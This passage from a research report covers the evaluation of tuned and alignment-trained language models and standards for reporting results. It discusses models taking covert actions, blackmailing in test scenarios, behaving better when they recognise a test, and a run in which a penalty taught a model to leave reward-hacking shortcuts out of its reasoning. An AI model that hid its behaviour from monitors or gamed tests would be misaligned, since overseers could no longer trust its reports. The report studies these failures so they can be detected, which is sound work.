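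The first experiment shows that reinforcement learning did not erase the benefit of the documents. The second is more direct evidence that reinforcement tuning can generalise, because the model was trained only on conversations and tested as an agent acting by itself. Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that this training "substantially reduced" misalignment, but in their results section they call the improvement "small but significant". They also report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but give no separate figures.

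### Covert actions in 26 unfamiliar tests

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, used a much wider range of test situations in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in a test. The method, deliberative alignment, combines supervised training with reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason about a set of written principles before it acts.

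The researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training data and comprised more than 180 environments. Training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from 13% to 0.4%. It also largely removed covert actions from a model the researchers had deliberately given a misaligned goal, though further attempts to provoke misbehaviour still succeeded.

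Schoen and colleagues then checked whether the models behaved well because they knew they were being tested. The models often mentioned an evaluation in their written reasoning, and experiments showed that being aware of one made them take fewer covert actions, while being unaware made them take more. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness explained part of the reduction in covert actions after training.

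### How recognising a test can imitate good behaviour

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

A worked example shows how awareness can produce a false gain. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and 5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share q of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

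5q + 20(1 − q) per cent

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in tests it recognises, and 20% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise. Before training it recognises 20% of the tests, so the measured rate of misbehaviour is 17%. If training only makes it better at recognising tests, so that it recognises 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 8%, but the model still misbehaves 20% of the time in real use.

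The same reasoning limits how much of o3's improvement test awareness could explain. Let q be the share of tests that the trained model recognises, and m its rate of covert actions in the tests it doesn't recognise. The unrecognised tests contribute m(1 − q) to the overall rate of 0.4%, so m can be at most 0.4/(1 − q) per cent. If the model recognised half the tests, m would be at most 0.8%, and if it recognised 80%, at most 2%. Awareness could easily explain part of the improvement, but it could explain all of it only if m had remained at 13%, which would require the model to recognise about 97% of the tests. This calculation assumes that the unrecognised tests offer about the same temptation as the others. It also counts silent recognition, which researchers can't measure by reading the model's reasoning.

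A model can recognise a test without intending to deceive. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has overfitted to peculiarities of the tests from one that uses those peculiarities strategically to pursue different goals in different settings. The two can behave identically in every test, so good scores can't show which kind a model is. In either case, the good behaviour may disappear once the model is deployed.

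### Changing the cues

To estimate the effect of recognition, researchers can run the same situations with more or fewer signs of testing. In the example above, suppose that removing implausible names and overly convenient evidence lowers the trained model's recognition from 80% to 30%. Its measured misbehaviour would rise from 8% to 15.5%. Dividing the change in misbehaviour by the change in recognition gives

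(15.5 − 8) / (80 − 30) = 0.15

Each percentage point of recognition therefore lowers the measured misbehaviour rate by 0.15 points. For the trained model, extrapolating from 30% recognition to none gives a rate of 15.5 + 30 × 0.15 = 20%. The same calculation also gives 20% for the untrained model, so the whole 9-point gain came from recognition. If the trained model's extrapolated rate had been 12%, training would have produced a real gain of 8 points.

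This method works only if the altered cues affect behaviour solely by changing whether the model recognises the test. Replacing an obviously fictional company with a realistic one might also make the harm seem more serious. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. If so, making a test look less fictional could reduce misbehaviour even though it also makes the test harder to recognise.

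Researchers also need a good measure of whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses two. The first is how often a model mentions a test without being asked, which misses models that recognise a test but don't mention it. The second is how well a model distinguishes tests from real use when asked to, but a model that can do this may not do it unprompted.

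Models may also inevitably recognise some tests, because a task with very high stakes is itself a sign of a test if nobody yet uses models for such work. The institute's researchers note that this doesn't necessarily invalidate the result, because if real tasks later look the same, the model will also identify them as possible tests and should behave the same way.

A more direct method is to change the model's internal activity rather than the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic researchers partly suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signal of being tested, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. The original score therefore depended partly on that signal, unless the intervention also disturbed something else. Suppressing an unrelated signal by the same amount would help check for this. Applying both interventions to the model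 before and after alignment training would show how much of the improvement from training remains when the signal is suppressed.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Much of this work relies on reading a model's reasoning, which is informative only if training has not taught the model what to leave out. In October 2026, Google described a training run that had done this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

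Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for this small run, which was not part of any production model, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

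Anyone who monitored only the language of the reasoning would have concluded that training had removed more than half of the problem, although evidence from the solutions suggested that it was getting worse. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, every 100 shortcuts at the start (11 silent and 89 open) would have become 126 by the end (46 silent and 80 open). Open shortcuts would have fallen by about a tenth, and silent ones would have increased to about four times their original number.

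In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run, though there was only one run of each kind.

Before the penalty, talk of shortcuts was a fairly good sign of shortcuts, because nothing in training encouraged the model to hide them. Once training rewarded the model for leaving out such talk, a drop in it could mean either that the model took fewer shortcuts or that it mentioned them less. Researchers could tell which only because they also measured shortcuts in the solutions themselves. The same problem arises with the medical rubrics, where scores rose during training while scores on physicians' criteria fell. The remedy in both cases is a grader that training has not influenced.

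Training can also make evaluation awareness harder to measure. If it discourages a model from mentioning tests, counting those mentions will no longer show how often the model recognises a test. Even without such training, written reasoning may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

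Training a model on cases that resemble a test can make the test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their dilemma training makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it in general. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways, but Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate was not a reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

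### Whether good behaviour usually carries over

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's success with the advice and constitution data seven months earlier.

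The two statements can both be true. Kutasov and colleagues set out to describe techniques that had worked unusually well, largely because they generalised. A study of the few successes will be encouraging even if most attempts fail. Even in their study, the dilemma training did not carry over to the audit. They also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a version of the sabotage test gave the AI a name other than Claude, evidently because some of its earlier safety training had become tied to the name.

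Other positive results from 2026 come from fairly well-defined problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each failure already had public benchmarks, which gave the agents a clear target. They would have no such target for failures that nobody has yet described, and those may matter most after release.

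What a model learns from alignment training also depends on what it has learned before. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of good behaviour, then gave them identical alignment training, and the models adopted different values. The same examples can therefore generalise well in one model and badly in another, so it is risky to assume that a training method tested on Sonnet 4 will work on a newer model.

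To estimate how often alignment training generalises, researchers would need to count failures as well as successes. They could choose a set of training recipes in advance, apply each to a current model with several training seeds, and report every result. The test should cover many kinds of situation that the developers have not used to improve the training. Adding more examples of one kind would not make up for covering too few kinds.

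Researchers should report each kind of situation separately, not just an average, because very bad behaviour in one kind could outweigh small gains in all the others. They should also repeat the tests with altered cues, using measures of behaviour that played no part in training. Lindsey's judgement would look too pessimistic if most recipes reduced misbehaviour in most unfamiliar situations, and the reductions remained when the model was less likely to recognise a test. It would look right if the gains were concentrated in situations that resembled the training data, or vanished when the model no longer suspected a test. Kutasov and colleagues suspect a third possibility, that only recipes which teach reasons generalise. Testing this would require matched datasets that show the same good actions in the same situations, with and without the explanations.

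A model with a perfect score on such tests could still fail on rare occasions. If it never misbehaves in 1,000 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the usual 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs). In a million similar uses, that would mean 3,000 failures. Records of what the model does after release are therefore also essential evidence, provided that someone checks its actions rather than relying on its own account of them.

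## What a paper should report, and what existing standards ask for

Each kind of claim about a tuned model needs its own comparison and its own held-out data. The table lists the minimum evidence that would support each of seven common claims. In the table, "starting model" means the model just before reinforcement tuning, tested with the best prompt the researchers can find for it.

| Claim | Comparator | What to hold out | What to repeat | Decisive ablation |
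|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | Starting model | Questions | Ten evaluation seeds on a small test, three training seeds | Rescore the same answers with a more flexible extractor |
| The reward caused the gain | Starting model | Questions newer than the model | Three training seeds for every reward | Reward at random, then for format alone |
| Generalises to new tasks | Starting model | Whole task families | Several families, three training seeds | Replace reinforcement with SFT on as many answers |
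| Transfers to new hospitals | SFT on the same records | Whole hospitals | Several hospitals, three training seeds | Relabel a sample from every site under one convention |
| Robust to altered inputs | Starting model, on both versions of each input | Kinds of alteration | Several kinds, three training seeds | Leave altered examples out of training |
| Coordinates well | One agent with at least as much compute | Partners | Several training runs, with every agent paired with every other | Replace messages with ones about another problem |
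| Behaves well in new situations | The model before alignment training | Kinds of situation, and the grader | Many kinds, three training seeds | Remove signs that the situation is a test |

A good result then permits the following wording, with a 95% interval around each main estimate.

| Claim | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| Higher score | "On new questions from this source, the tuned model scores X points higher." |
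| The reward caused the gain | "For this model, rewarding correct answers added X points more than random or format rewards did." |
| Generalises to new tasks | "Across N task families left out of training, the gain averaged X points." |
| Transfers to new hospitals | "At N hospitals that supplied no training data, the gain averaged X points and ranged from Y to Z." |
| Robust to altered inputs | "When we changed this feature of the input, the score fell by X points, compared with Y for the starting model." |
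| Coordinates well | "With unfamiliar partners, the team scored X points more than one agent using as many tokens." |
| Behaves well in new situations | "In N unfamiliar kinds of situation, misbehaviour fell from X% to Y%, and stayed low when there were fewer signs of a test." |

The claim "our method improves reasoning" is much broader than any of these. Supporting it would also require testing several different starting models, because random rewards and answer formats affected some models far more than others.

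Three training seeds per method is a bare minimum. Suppose a team compares two methods, and scores from repeated runs of each have a standard deviation of 1 point. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average score extends 4.3 points either way with two runs of each method, 2.3 with three, 1.5 with five and 0.9 with ten. With three runs of each, the team can therefore establish a gain of 3 points but not one of 2.

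### Standards for testing a finished model

Hochlehnert and colleagues, who re-tested the small maths models, give the most specific advice on repeated evaluation. For a test as small as AIME'24, they recommend using at least ten evaluation seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation. They also recommend choosing the temperature separately for each model and keeping it fixed across tasks, allowing room for long answers, using an extractor that recognises equivalent expressions, and releasing the code, prompts and outputs. They don't mention training seeds, so a team could follow all of this advice after training a model once.

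In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide's practices are voluntary and cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews the draft practice by practice. The draft identifies two sources of uncertainty, the sampling of answers and the choice of questions, which Wang also separates. It also suggests qualifying claims and reporting results for each question as well as totals.

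The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated trials to be a basic requirement, and ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models. An agent that scores 70% might fail the same 30% of tasks every time, or fail different tasks in each run. Only in the first case can users avoid the failures by not giving the agent those tasks.

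NIST has also published AI 800-3, which analyses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks using generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates several sources of variation together. This method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

Guidance from July 2026 builds on the AI 800-2 draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) comes from a network of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Three of its recommendations would help with problems described in earlier sections:

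- Use the same scoring rules and graders for every model, even if each model gets its own prompt.
- If the test procedure changes between runs, record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.
- Check an automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

The guide doesn't cover agents or tests of how a model tends to behave, so it offers little help with claims about coordination or alignment. It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

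For agents, the guide refers evaluators to several other works, including the 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues that introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist is mainly for people who build benchmarks, and covers whether a task requires the ability it is supposed to test and whether the grader recognises success. Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, counted some empty responses as successes. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in the same benchmark that made agents look overconfident when they had solved the task.

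### Standards for papers and medical studies

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires a checklist with every submitted paper. In the 2025 version, authors had to say whether their results had error bars and which source of variation the bars captured. The examples included a model's random initialisation, so this checklist comes closest to covering training seeds. However, authors could answer "no" to the error-bar question and explain that calculating the bars would have taken too much compute. Another question covered how much compute the experiments used.

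*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) sets out 19 main items and 50 sub-items for medical studies. Authors should report the seed and temperature used to generate answers, how they selected prompts, and how much compute they needed. They should also give the dates of the oldest and newest text in the development and test data, which helps readers judge the risk of contamination. Studies that evaluate a model on patient records should describe the data from each source or setting separately.

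TRIPOD-LLM has no item that requires confidence intervals. Authors must report performance on measures they specified in advance, but statistical uncertainty appears only among the limitations to discuss. The *TRIPOD+AI Checklist*, part of the 2024 guideline for medical prediction models that TRIPOD-LLM extends, does require confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. Another of its items covers differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, patients and outcome, which should reveal differences in label conventions. A team that tunes a language model to classify patients would do well to use both lists.

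### What the standards leave out

The next table compares the standards on repeated testing and four other requirements. It omits the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers the quality of the benchmark rather than how researchers trained the model.

| Standard | Uncertainty in the test | Training seeds | Placebo rewards | Matched budgets | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Ten evaluation seeds, with standard deviation | No | No | No | No |
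| NIST draft and international guide | Trials per question, number of questions | No | No | Left to the evaluator | No |
| NeurIPS checklist | Error bars, or a reason for omitting them | One possible source of error bars | No | Compute reported, not matched | No |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Discussed as a limitation | No | No | Compute reported, not matched | No |
| TRIPOD+AI | Confidence intervals | No | No | No | No |

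None of these standards requires a placebo reward or cross-play, or makes repeated training a condition of claiming that a method works. One reason is that several are for outside evaluators of finished models, who can't retrain the model or change its reward. Conferences and journals that publish papers on training therefore have to set these requirements.

Reporting compute is a much weaker standard than matching it across the systems being compared. If a paper states that a team of agents used 20,000 tokens per question, readers still don't know what a single agent would have scored with the same number of tokens.

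Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a more suitable format for matched budgets, including a seven-item checklist. The format tracks six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to tools or checking programs. It shows whether a study held each one equal, matched it approximately, measured it without matching it, or didn't report it. A team that matches only total tokens can then claim an advantage for that budget without implying that its method was equally fast or cheap.

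Cross-play has no comparable form, but a useful entry would need only the full matrix of scores, the number of independent training runs behind it, and a description of how the partners differed.

### How often papers comply

Many papers don't meet even simple reporting requirements. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2024. All of them named the model, but only 27.6% gave its exact version. Full prompts appeared in 41.1%, and 22.8% said how many times the researchers asked each question. Of the 51 studies that repeated their questions, only 28 analysed whether the answers agreed.

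Suh and colleagues also compared papers from before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online. Reporting did not improve significantly on any item about the models or their outputs, and the share of papers that reported their full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This is weak evidence about the guideline's effect. The later papers cover only five months, so many authors had probably finished their studies before they could have read it. The journal version came out in January 2025, after the review period ended.

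Other medical reviews found similar gaps:

- *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* covers 28 studies of cancer patients and reports average adherence to TRIPOD+AI of 60%. Only five of the studies met the item that includes variation in performance.
- *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and found that they seldom reported sharing code.
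- *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* compares machine-learning models with conventional ones. The reviewers used TRIPOD+AI for the first group and the older TRIPOD for the second, so the extra items in TRIPOD+AI may explain part of the lag.

Most of these studies did not involve reinforcement tuning. For tuned maths models, Hochlehnert and colleagues list how many answers per question the developers used to calculate their AIME'24 scores. Of ten reinforcement-tuned models, six were scored on at least ten answers per question, two on four or five, and two on one. The three Open-RS models were scored on 32, but their reported gains did not hold up, so repeated testing by the developers is not enough on its own.

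### Rewriting a claim of six points at unseen hospitals

Suppose a team tunes a language model with GRPO to extract findings from chest X-ray reports. The abstract of its paper contains this sentence:

> Our GRPO-tuned model is robust and gains 6 points at unseen hospitals.

The sentence leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. These are the missing facts, with invented answers from the team's records:

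| Missing fact | Answer |
|---|---|
| What the points measure | Micro-F1, from 0 to 100 |
| Comparator for the 6 points | The untuned model |
| A stronger comparator | SFT on the same training reports |
| Number of new hospitals | Six, with 400 test reports each |
| Influence of those hospitals on development | None, including on the choice of checkpoint |
| Label convention | The same at every hospital |
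| Training seeds | Three for each method |
| Scores at the training hospital | 75 for GRPO, 70 for SFT |

The scores at the new hospitals, averaged over the training seeds, are:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 56 | 50 | 55 | 45 | 56 | 50 | 52 |
| SFT | 60 | 52 | 57 | 49 | 58 | 54 | 55 |
| GRPO | 66 | 56 | 56 | 54 | 59 | 57 | 58 |
| GRPO minus SFT | +6 | +4 | −1 | +5 | +1 | +3 | +3 |

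The 6-point gain is real, but SFT on the same reports achieves half of it. The word "robust" is wrong if it means a smaller drop from the training hospital to the new ones, because GRPO loses 17 points and SFT loses 15.

GRPO's gains over SFT have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the mean gain has a standard error of 2.6/√6 = 1.06. With six hospitals, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the mean, from 0.3 to 5.7 points. That interval doesn't fully account for variation between training runs, because a lucky run can raise the scores at all six hospitals together.

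Averaged over the hospitals, the three GRPO runs scored 57.6, 58.0 and 58.4, and the three SFT runs scored 54.7, 55.0 and 55.3. The standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.3, which gives the difference a further standard error of √(0.4²/3 + 0.3²/3) = 0.29. The combined standard error is √(1.06² + 0.29²) = 1.10, and the interval widens slightly, to about 0.2 to 5.8. The team can now write:

> At six hospitals that supplied no data for training or checkpoint selection, GRPO scored 3.0 micro-F1 points higher than SFT trained on the same reports (58.0 against 55.0). The 95% interval, 0.2 to 5.8, reflects variation between hospitals and between three training seeds per method. We tested 400 reports per hospital, and the gain ranged from −1 to +6 points. Scores were lower than at the training hospital, by 17 points with GRPO and 15 with SFT.

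The new version is longer and less impressive, but a seventh hospital could learn from it that GRPO probably helps on average, that the benefit may be very small, and that the hospital should test the model on its own reports first. The phrase "on the same training reports" also shows that the team matched the data but not the compute.

### Which checks are cheap

The cost of a check depends mostly on whether it requires new answers, new training or new data.

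| What the check requires | Examples |
|---|---|
| Only the saved answers | Comparing models question by question, trying another extractor, publishing results for each question |
| More answers from existing models | Ten evaluation seeds, better prompts for the starting model, a vote with the same token budget as a team, placebo messages, cross-play between saved agents |
| More training | Extra training seeds, random and format rewards, matched SFT |
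| New data or people | More hospitals, relabelling, human partners |

Running extra evaluation seeds takes little compute compared with training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 512 answers at every training step, while ten evaluation seeds on AIME'24 require 300. If the answers are of similar length, the evaluation takes less compute than one training step.

Repeated training takes the most compute. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, Jordan and colleagues (2024) suggested that reliable benchmarking of reinforcement learning methods is computationally infeasible. Using a smaller model can make part of the work feasible. For example, training with correct, random and format-only rewards, and with SFT, takes 12 runs if each uses three seeds. If compute is proportional to model size, a run with 1.5 billion parameters takes about 1.5/7 = 0.21 times as much as one with 7 billion, so all 12 small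 runs would take about as much as 2.6 large ones.

Small-model runs are good for finding software errors, ruling out unpromising recipes and getting a first estimate of training noise. That estimate will probably be too high for a larger model, since the 32-billion-parameter programming models varied less between training runs than the 7-billion-parameter ones. Placebo results are harder to apply to a larger model, because they depend on the starting model's habits and knowledge. A team with enough compute for only one extra full-size run to test what the reward contributed should probably train with a random reward. Format effects also vary with the model, but rescoring saved answers from the full-size model tests for many of them with almost no extra compute.

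The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it an open question whether less compute-intensive versions of evaluations count as good practice. Sharing a test saves each team from building its own secret one, but it can't replace repeated training. NIST (2026), for example, has started a programme called AI Technology Evaluation, which tests volunteers' models on data that the developers never see.

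When a team can't afford a check, it should narrow its claim and tell readers what remains unknown. For example:

- **One training run:** "We trained each model once. The intervals cover the test questions and sampled answers, so another training run could give a different result."
- **No placebo reward:** "Scores rose during training, but we did not test whether a random reward would have raised them too."
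- **No matched budget:** "The team used 23 times as many tokens as the single agent, and we do not know how much of the gain came from the extra tokens."
- **One new hospital:** "The model gained 6 points at this hospital. We cannot estimate its average gain at others."

A general remark such as "our study has limitations" gives readers none of this information.

### Whether checklists encourage box-ticking

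Authors can complete a checklist without improving their study, and reviewers may mistake the completed form for good evidence. The TRIPOD+AI item on differences between clusters, such as hospitals, applies only "if examined". One study team entered "Not applicable" for this item. The rules allow that answer, so a team can complete the form without finding out whether its model works better at some hospitals than at others.

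Questions that ask for specific results are harder to answer emptily. A team can say yes to "Did you consider other explanations for the gain?" without having tested any, but to answer "How many points did a random reward add, and over how many training seeds?" it must run the experiment or admit that it didn't. The answers would also matter more if each one determined what the paper could claim. A team that left the random-reward entry blank could still publish its higher score, but it could not write that rewarding correct answers had caused the gain.

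Reviewers need the prompts and saved outputs to check whether the comparator had a sensible prompt and whether the grader misread its answers, because even a well-written checklist doesn't give them enough information to judge. It is unknown whether enforcing the checklist would improve the studies themselves or only the completed forms. Journals could find out by requiring it for a random half of their submissions, then having outside researchers re-test a sample of models from both halves.
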